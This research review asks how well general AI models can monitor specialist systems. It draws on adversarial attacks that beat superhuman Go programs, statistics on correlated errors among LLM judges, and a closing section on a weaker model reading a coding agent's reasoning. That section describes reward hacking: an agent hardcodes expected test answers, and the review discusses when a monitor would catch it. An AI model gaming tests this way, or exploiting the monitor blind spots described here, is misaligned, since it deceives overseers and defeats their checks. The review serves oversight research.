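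In a later, more encouraging test, *Diagnostic Role of ChatGPT in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2026) found that ChatGPT's readings of scans agreed with radiologists' reports with a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When Chavoshi and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reports instead, its kappa with human labels was 0.92. A VLM's answer may also depend less on the image than it appears to. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models still gave the original diagnosis after researchers digitally removed lesions from brain scans.

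*Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (Erickson and Salehi, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of the two tasks. It tested how well five open models could identify the same 18 findings in chest scans and in radiologists' reports of those scans. Their AUROC was 0.93 to 0.99 on the reports and 0.62 to 0.75 on the scans. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, took about four seconds per report and more than four minutes per scan on the same computer. The true gap in AUROC may be smaller, because the correct answers came from the reports and the models had to judge each scan slice by slice without reasoning first.

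Clef, the best of the five models on these scans, scored 0.96 for fluid around the lungs, which is often large and obvious. It scored 0.43, worse than guessing, for lung nodules, which are small. If general models have the same weakness on head scans, they will mostly confirm the large bleeds that detectors already catch and miss the small ones where a second opinion would be most useful. Tests of the strongest models of late 2026 on whole head scans, with separate results for the bleeds that a commercial detector missed, would show whether this weakness persists.

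## Superhuman Go programs and a weakness that amateurs can see

General models may be worst at spotting the small bleeds that haemorrhage detectors also miss. In a well-documented case from Go, by contrast, a specialist program that plays far better than any human makes a mistake that a modest player can see. Other strong Go programs have the same weakness, so it is a good test of what kind of monitor might catch it.

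### How Go programs passed human level

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group.

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts that AlphaGo's only loss followed a move by Lee that it had not predicted. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, came out in 2019 and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses both to explore promising lines of play, and usually finds better moves than the network would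 alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the final result of each game, which makes the next search stronger.

Humans can no longer compete with the top Go programs on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, beat KataGo two games to one, but he began each game with two extra stones. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to Live in the Future.

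### A novice-level program that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the network about any position, but had no access to its weights. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The team added a rule to prevent this and trained a new attacker, which found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captured the ring.

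The table shows how often this "cyclic" attack beat the strongest KataGo network of the time. The number of visits is roughly the number of positions KataGo's search examines before each move.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. More search helps, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from lost games, and it still chose a losing move every time.

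The attacker plays badly. It played members of the public in more than 2,300 online games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level. A novice on the team beat it playing both black and white. It beats KataGo only because it has learned to exploit a particular weakness.

People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help against a KataGo bot, the strongest bot available on the KGS server. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones. In Shin's match, by contrast, the best human player needed two extra stones to win two games out of three.

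### A race that a beginner can count

In a typical cyclic attack, KataGo's black stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's white stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring with more white stones. KataGo can usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it before the attacker captures the ring.

Suppose the ring has eight liberties, five outside it and three inside that it shares with the small white group. Suppose also that neither group can survive without capturing the other. Black needs three moves to fill the inner liberties and capture the white stones. If Black ignores White's first three moves around the outside, two outer liberties remain, and Black can still win the race just in time. If Black also ignores the fourth, White can capture the ring first.

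Real positions are messier, but a modest player can still follow the ring around, see that it has no way out and start capturing the stones in the middle. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The attacker began its encirclement at move 74 and took more than 100 moves to complete it. KataGo could have saved the ring until the attacker's move 189, and the team's expert judged that someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move.

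In a typical loss, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A monitor triggered by a drop in that estimate would therefore have raised its alarm too late.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each one.

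The first defence was already part of KataGo's official training. Since December 2022, a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, had started from positions like those in the cyclic attack. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker, but it lost to retrained versions. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and then a new attacker learned to beat KataGo.

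The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on larger groups. The team therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The program reached the level of top human players.

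The table shows how each program did with 65,536 visits against an attacker trained against it. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker, including its earlier versions, with that used to train the program it attacked.

| Defended program | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% | 13% of the program's |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
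| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The two versions faced different attackers, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, none of the defended programs learned a general rule for protecting rings. The attackers found rings of other shapes and sizes, which a person would see as much the same problem. Pelrine needed only three attempts to beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits with one of these variations.

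Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring, so a monitor that only looked for rings would miss it. The attack leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, which later brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but was much less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe this design as more robust than a purely convolutional one but still vulnerable. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the current version may be harder to beat.

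### Why a second Go program may be a poor monitor

Another strong Go program used to check KataGo's moves may have the same weakness. The original attacker trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games (6%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (4%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same strategy, and other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

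The transformer has the same weakness. In an 11-by-11 position that Black was winning, it gave White an 80% chance of victory at 512 visits. When the team changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%, which was about right. Tseng and colleagues suspect the common cause is self-play. A program that trains only against itself has an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never learn that a ring is in danger. A second program trained in the same way could agree with KataGo's evaluation because it makes the same mistake.

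These results don't measure how often a second program would miss KataGo's mistakes. To measure that, researchers would have to give both programs the same positions, much as others have compared the errors of language models. A program may also survive an attack without recognising it. One early version of KataGo escaped some attacks, apparently because it played cautiously when far ahead.

A much weaker program can judge who is winning better than a stronger one if it has trained on similar games. KataGo, playing without search, won 1.2% of 250 games against the attacker that used the passing trick. Yet after its last move before the end of each game, its estimate of its chance of winning was always above 99.5%. The attacker's network estimated its own chance at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right. But it had trained on games like these, so its accuracy doesn't show that a weak observer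 would recognise a new failure.

### Whether language models can follow the board

A general model doesn't learn Go mainly through self-play, so it may not share this blind spot. But to notice the danger, it has to work out which stones are connected, count their liberties and consider what the opponent will do next.

The closest published test is *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which has models find the key first move in problems about saving or capturing a group of stones. The models either chose from four moves or answered without being given options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. KataGo had only 200 visits per problem.

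| System | Easy, four choices | Easy, open | Hard, four choices | Hard, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 58% | 42% |

Gemini did better than KataGo on the easy open problems. This may be because KataGo plays to win the whole game, while the test accepts only the move that settles the local problem. On the hard problems with four choices, Gemini and Kimi scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Bai and colleagues found that models lost track of the stones, misread coordinates and failed to check the opponent's replies. The best general models are now stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro and would probably score higher.

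A model can learn to play good Go moves without learning to judge the board reliably. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), top amateur players judged that LoGos, a language model trained to play Go, chose good moves in 96.5% of cases but explained them correctly in only 55.6%.

Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested a version of LoGos on a simpler skill, recognising whether a move would leave an enemy group with one liberty. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of a single stone, so that the move created this threat in one position but not the other. The model got both right in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it reported a threat both times. It recognised 69.8% of real threats to groups of two stones, but only 58.0% of those to groups of five or more. This is worrying for a monitor that has to judge a large ring, but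 the test covered only one fairly small model.

Long games are another problem. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* reports that predictions get worse as the list of moves grows, whereas KataGo works from the current board. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o had similar trouble reconstructing chess positions from longer lists of moves. In the cyclic attack, the decisive moment can come nearly 200 moves into the game.

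This part of the task seems fixable. A language model trained on Go predicted the next board correctly 99.44% of the time in *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025). An engineer could also give the monitor the current board, or have ordinary software list each group and its liberties. Chen and colleagues suggest combining language models with search and this kind of exact calculation.

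### Raising the alarm in time

Tseng and colleagues conclude that an amateur could defend against these attacks virtually every time. But their definition of robustness assumes an all-knowing observer who decides when to hand the game to a human. A monitor must notice the danger by itself, among many moves where KataGo is right and an amateur's objection would be wrong.

The alarm also has to come well before the capture. In a sample of games in which KataGo used relatively little search, its last chance to save the ring came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture, counting both players' moves. In games with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. In one of Pelrine's games, the ring was beyond saving nearly 40 moves before its capture, even though it still had several liberties. A simple program that sounded an alarm when a group had one liberty left would have sounded it far too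 late.

An earlier alarm is more likely to be wrong, because encircled groups often survive. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already effectively dead. Tseng and colleagues point out that this habit could accidentally defeat an attack, but it also wastes moves. If KataGo makes 120 moves in a game and a monitor wrongly objects to 1% of them, the monitor will raise about one false alarm per game. An overseer that replaced KataGo's move each time could lose games that KataGo would have won.

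The Go experiments are strong evidence that a program can play at a superhuman level and still have a serious blind spot, and that much weaker players can recognise the danger once they look at the right part of the board. But none of these studies had a general model watch KataGo's games and decide when to object. The language-model tests used isolated problems, often with the relevant group or move already picked out, so they did not test the hardest part of a monitor's job, which is noticing the danger during a game.

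## Language models judging other models and sharing their mistakes

Several strong Go programs have the same weakness as KataGo, but nobody has measured how many of KataGo's mistakes they would repeat. Language models are easier to compare because many have been tested on the same questions, which have known answers. These comparisons give some idea of how well one model can protect against another's mistakes.

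### How often both systems fail

If a specialist is wrong on a share *p* of cases and its monitor is wrong on a share *q*, then

P(both wrong) = *pq* + *c*

Here *c* is the covariance of their errors. It is zero if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to occur on the same cases. It equals *r*√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)], where *r* is the correlation between the errors.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. The table compares independent errors with errors that overlap enough for the models to give the same answer 90% of the time.

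| | Independent errors | Same answer on 90% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Only one right | 18% | 10% |

Error consistency expresses this overlap as a single number. It is the amount of agreement beyond chance, divided by the largest amount possible. Two independent models would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the questions, so

*k* = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

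A score of 0 means the models' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they are always right or wrong together.

Suppose one model monitors the other and raises an alarm whenever their answers differ. The monitor catches 90% of the other model's mistakes if their errors are independent, but only half if their error consistency is 0.44. The higher consistency also lowers the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 6%, because the two models are more often right on the same questions.

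A monitor can have a low score and still be useless when the specialist is much more accurate. Suppose the specialist is right on 99% of cases, the monitor is right on 90%, and the monitor is wrong every time the specialist is. The monitor then catches none of the specialist's mistakes, yet the error consistency is only 0.17 and the correlation is 0.30. An engineer should therefore look at the share of the specialist's failures that the monitor misses. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) makes the similar point that two groups of AI agents can agree equally often but have very different error correlations on good and bad cases.

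### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to make programs reliable by having several teams each write a version of the same program. A computer would run all the versions and take the majority's answer. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

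Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while the published failure rates imply only about 126 such inputs if the errors had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities often failed together, so having the same teacher wasn't the only cause. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision.

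In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of the students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs used the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

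Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three failed on an average of 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Redundancy therefore protected well against unusual mistakes but much less well against common ones.

### A measure that separates different wrong answers

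Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. But a monitor can still detect a problem when its wrong answer differs from that of the model it oversees. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which is calculated on multiple-choice questions in three steps.

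1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. This is the chance that they would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, *A*.
2. Calculate the agreement expected from independent models. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each question has *n* options, this is *E* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*n* − 1). The calculation assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.
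3. CAPA is (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*), the same adjustment for chance as in error consistency.

Suppose the two models from the earlier example now have four options per question and are completely confident in every answer. Their CAPA is 0.46 if they always pick the same wrong option on the 5% of questions that both get wrong, and 0.20 if they always pick different wrong options.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it also avoids exaggerating small differences between models. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ although both models are almost undecided. CAPA treats this pair much like any other pair of undecided models. However, a monitor that answers only "normal" or "anomaly" has just one possible wrong answer in each case, so two monitors that are both wrong have always given the same wrong answer.

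### Judges favour models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language models are too generous to models like themselves. Nine models judged 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions from 14 subjects. Each of the 39 models answered every question twice, once with multiple-choice options and once in its own words. The team calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

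Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly reasonable, since a good judge will resemble other good models and should score them highly. But a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for each model's accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

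The remaining correlation was lower for the larger judges (0.35 to 0.45) than for the smaller ones (0.60 to 0.65). All nine judges are well behind current models, so the size of the effect may have changed. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also links shared errors to judges that approve too much, and reports that models from different families can share errors.

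Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found another problem directly relevant to specialists. They marked other models' answers using one model's answers as the key. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

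A specialist is usually more accurate than its overseer. Suppose the specialist is right on 99% of yes-or-no cases, the overseer is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. The two will disagree on 10.8% of cases, and the specialist will be wrong in only one in 12 of those. A general model that repeats the specialist's task will therefore raise mostly false alarms, even if it shares none of the specialist's blind spots. It would do better to check something it knows more about, such as what a truck is carrying.

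### What a weaker teacher can add

A less capable model can have knowledge that a stronger one lacks. Goel and colleagues studied this through weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels examples and a larger model learns from the labels. The larger model often outperforms the small one, and researchers had mainly explained this as the labels bringing out knowledge the larger model already has.

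The team paired each of four small models (one to three billion parameters) with each of three larger ones (seven to nine billion). They trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks, for 180 runs. The larger model improved most on tasks where it differed most from the smaller model that taught it. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

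| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger model before training | 75.1% |
| Small teacher | 79.2% |
| Larger model after learning from the teacher | 82.5% |
| Larger model after learning from the correct answers | 86.3% |
| Estimated limit if it also gained everything the teacher knew | 89.2% |

To find the source of the improvement, the team looked at test questions that the teacher got right but the larger model got wrong even after training on the correct answers. A larger model that had learned from the teacher got 42% of these right, so it had apparently gained some new knowledge.

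The "weak" teacher was a small specialist that had already trained on the task, so it began four points ahead of the larger general model. Here a specialist taught a generalist, the reverse of a generalist overseeing a specialist, but the result still supports the idea that two models can correct each other if they have learned different things. It does not show that either model would detect the other's mistakes during use, because the larger model learned from a whole set of labels and did not have to judge individual answers.

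### Better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard, using two collections of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores, so their mistakes were more alike. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, which suggests difficulty wasn't the main reason for the trend. Another network design, Mamba, didn't seem to make models much more diverse.

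Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer raised the agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2 points. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures. When two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between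 the two.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairings. The models' departures from human ratings were again strongly correlated with one another, though people can reasonably disagree about such ratings.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, examined whether a group of models makes a better judge than one, using nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct.

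Kohli estimated how many independent judges the group was worth with the formula

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas a simulation of independent judges predicted less than one.

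*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that stronger judges share more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better in 400 pairs. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Large commercial models had an average error correlation of only 0.07 with five small open models, which were right about 66% of the time.

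This seems to favour a small, different model as a monitor. The joint-failure formula roughly estimates the downside of using one. Suppose one of the three strong judges makes the original choice, and a second model flags the choice whenever it disagrees.

| Second model | Mistakes caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another of the strong judges | 40% | 4% | 50% |
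| One of the small open models | 55% | 33% | 13% |

The small model catches more mistakes because its errors are nearly independent, but it raises about nine times as many false alarms. A monitor has to be accurate as well as different from the system it watches. Combining both kinds of judge didn't solve this, since a vote of six commercial and five small models was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone.

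Voting cannot correct a mistake that every model makes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models it compared missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about twice as many as the overlap in errors between pairs of models would predict.

### Hard questions can look like shared blind spots

In the opening example, each model was right on 90% of the questions, and both were wrong on 5%. This could happen without any shared weakness. Suppose 80% of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model guesses at random on the rest. Each is then right 90% of the time, and both are wrong on a quarter of the hard questions, or 5% of the total. The error consistency is 0.44 even though the guesses are independent.

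In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this objection to the work of both Goel's and Kim's teams. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote Kim's paper. The three reanalysed the two leaderboards with a standard method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability *θ*, each question's easiness *d*, and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, *a*. The chance of a right answer is an S-shaped function of *aθ* + *d*. Only the correlation left over after this calculation counts as excess.

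On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. Some remained on the Hugging Face data, where models clustered more by developer and family than by subject.

Jo and colleagues also show that their method can hide real similarity between models. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to vanish, because the method treated any question that all of them missed as hard. It reappeared when they added models from other companies. They prove that a flexible enough idea of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors, so an analyst has to decide in advance what counts as difficulty.

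Measuring difficulty with people or models outside the group avoids part of this problem. Kohli measured it by how much the hundred people who had answered each question disagreed, which explained 7% of the group's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models had found each pair, and the correlation between large models stayed at 0.47. But strong models may find different things hard than people or small models do, so neither result is conclusive.

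When a monitor and the system it oversees fail together, the cause affects the fix more than the risk. If both fail on a foggy road, the failure goes unnoticed whether they share a blind spot or fog is simply difficult. Switching to another developer's monitor can help only with a shared blind spot, so if the fog itself is the problem, an engineer needs a different sensor.

### Errors in the answer key

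A faulty answer key can also make independent models appear to share mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, but the key is wrong on 5% of the questions. When both models correctly answer a question that has a wrong key, both are scored as wrong. Each model then appears to be 90.5% accurate, and their errors appear to have a correlation of about 0.45.

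This problem gets worse as models improve, because a larger share of their apparent mistakes are errors in the answer key. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined difficult collections of images and found that, for the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the errors were on images with wrong or doubtful labels. Faulty labels could therefore explain part of the apparent trend towards more similar mistakes.

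Errors in answer keys don't fully explain shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models' errors were strongly shared when they estimated quantities. A check flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were compared with a carefully tested reference, and they still failed together ten times as often as they would have if they had failed independently.

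Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to choose more independent models without labelled failures in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compressed pairs of answers that 38 models gave to open-ended prompts. If two answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they have many patterns in common. On ten sets of exam questions, the pairs of models with the most similar patterns had an excess-agreement score of 0.17, and the least similar pairs scored 0.09. The calculation allowed for how often other models chose each wrong answer. The effect is modest, and even the least similar pairs agreed on mistakes more than chance would predict.

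### From exam questions to specialists

These experiments compare general language models, mostly on questions with a few possible answers. The models have learned from much the same internet text. A driving system or a Go program has learned from very different data, so it may share fewer mistakes with a general monitor. Monitoring also differs from answering questions. Most of the figures measure whether two models get the same question wrong, but a monitor can sometimes recognise a bad answer to a question it couldn't have solved.

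Image classification provides one of the closest comparisons between generalists and specialists. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 31,250 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection used to train and test image classifiers. They then compared general models with specialists trained on ImageNet. The best specialist, EVA-02, was right on 90% of the pictures, and GPT-4o on 82%.

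However, GPT-4o did better than EVA-02 on 1,894 pictures for which the relabelling gave a single new label that contradicted the original. GPT-4o was right on 38% of these and EVA-02 on 27%. The specialist had probably learned some of the original labellers' habits along with their mistakes, while the general model had learned what the objects are called elsewhere. This kind of difference makes a generalist attractive as an overseer, but GPT-4o was still wrong on most of these pictures, and the published accuracies don't show how often it was right when EVA-02 was wrong.

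Some pairs of image models seem to make independent errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) selected GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 (a model that matches images with text) for that reason. Both learned from large amounts of web data, so models that share a data source don't always make the same mistakes.

Specialised systems do not necessarily make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with two systems built specifically to grade text. Both kinds of judge made many of the same errors, and the language models also made nearly all of one specialised system's confident mistakes. Possible reasons include similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human graders.

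### When a specialist comes from a general model

There is less reason to expect specialists to make different mistakes from a general-purpose overseer when they began as general models themselves. Most newer robot policies began this way. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) explains that they inherit the general model's understanding of scenes and instructions. The robot policy π0.5 comes from Google's PaliGemma, and Waymo used Gemini to train part of its driving system. If PaliGemma confuses two kinds of container, π0.5 may reach for the wrong one, and a monitor built on PaliGemma may approve the mistake.

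*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, treats common ancestry between models as a matter of degree. Two models can share training data, a base model, a training method, a developer's testing practices, or the tools and prompts used with them. An engineer who picks a monitor from a different company removes some of these links, but the monitor may still have been trained on almost the same data.

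The evidence on how much a shared origin matters is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer or architecture had a clear but moderate effect. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random starting point, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But among large commercial models, those from different companies shared about as many errors as three Google models did. A difference in ability seemed to matter more, since the errors of large and small models had a correlation of 0.07.

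That would help a strong general model oversee π0.5, because PaliGemma is a fairly weak model. A later, larger version was right on 48% of Kisel and colleagues' pictures, far below GPT-4o's 82%. A current general model could well recognise objects that PaliGemma cannot. Even a model closely related to π0.5 may be useful with the right readout, since a small probe trained on PaliGemma's activations was good at detecting π0.5's failures. But no one has compared that probe with the same kind of probe on an unrelated model of similar ability, which would show how much the shared ancestry hurts detection.

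### The measurement that is missing

Published tests of robot and driving monitors usually report how many failures each monitor catches. Any mistakes the monitor shares with the specialist lower this number, but the number alone doesn't show by how much. A monitor that misses 40% of a robot's failures might be poor at the task in general, or it might be a good monitor with the same blind spots as the robot.

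*Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a ratio that could separate these explanations. It is the rate at which the specialist's errors get past the monitor, divided by the rate expected if the two systems failed independently. To find the expected rate, an engineer needs to test the monitor on failures that didn't come from the specialist. For a robot arm, people could stage them by operating the arm themselves. If the monitor missed 20% of the staged failures but 40% of the robot's own, the ratio would be 2. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence, as long as the staged failures were about as hard to see as the real ones.

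The same recordings could go to several monitors, including one that shares the specialist's ancestry and one that does not. Human reviewers would have to label the outcomes without knowing any system's conclusions. Otherwise, the labels could repeat the systems' mistakes, just as a radiologist who has seen the haemorrhage detector's result can repeat its mistake in the report.

Such an experiment needs many failures. If a monitor misses 10 of 20 failures, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found that many reported differences between image models were too small to distinguish from chance. The problem is worst for the most reliable specialists, because they rarely fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue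 that when the required failure rate is extremely low, testing can't establish that separately written programs fail independently. A robot that fails in a tenth of its runs can produce enough failures in a few weeks, but a robotaxi company may need to pool years of rare incidents or rely on simulated ones.

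## A weaker general model monitoring a coding agent, and what this means for AI control

A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, usually writes out its reasoning before it acts. With a robot policy, which outputs movements, or a haemorrhage detector, which outputs a label, people have to infer the reasons from results or internal activations. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tested whether a weaker model could use a coding agent's written reasoning by having GPT-4o monitor a stronger reasoning model while it trained on coding tasks.

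The stronger model was itself a general language model, so it was a specialist only in the sense that it was much better than GPT-4o at the task. A capable coding agent may also break a rule deliberately, which is not a concern when a robot arm drops a cup.

### Finding a shortcut in the code or in the reasoning

A coding agent usually earns its reward in training by passing tests, which it can do by solving the problem or by exploiting the tests. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list, and the tests use five particular lists. An agent could store the five correct answers and return them. A monitor that sees only the code has to work out what the stored answers are for, and in a large program they might look like an ordinary way to save time. If the agent has written that it will return the expected values because sorting is too slow, a monitor that can read this explanation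 doesn't have to infer their purpose from the code.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a 2025 study, apparently the OpenAI study, in which a general model monitored a stronger agent and did better when it read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. This second-hand account supports the direction of the difference but not its size.

The advantage probably applies much more to deliberate shortcuts than to honest mistakes. Mathematical errors by strong solvers were hard to catch because the reasoning read well, and a solver that hasn't noticed its mistake won't write that the answer is wrong. But an agent that decides to exploit a test may well describe its plan, and a monitor needs much less skill to understand that plan than to find a subtle error.

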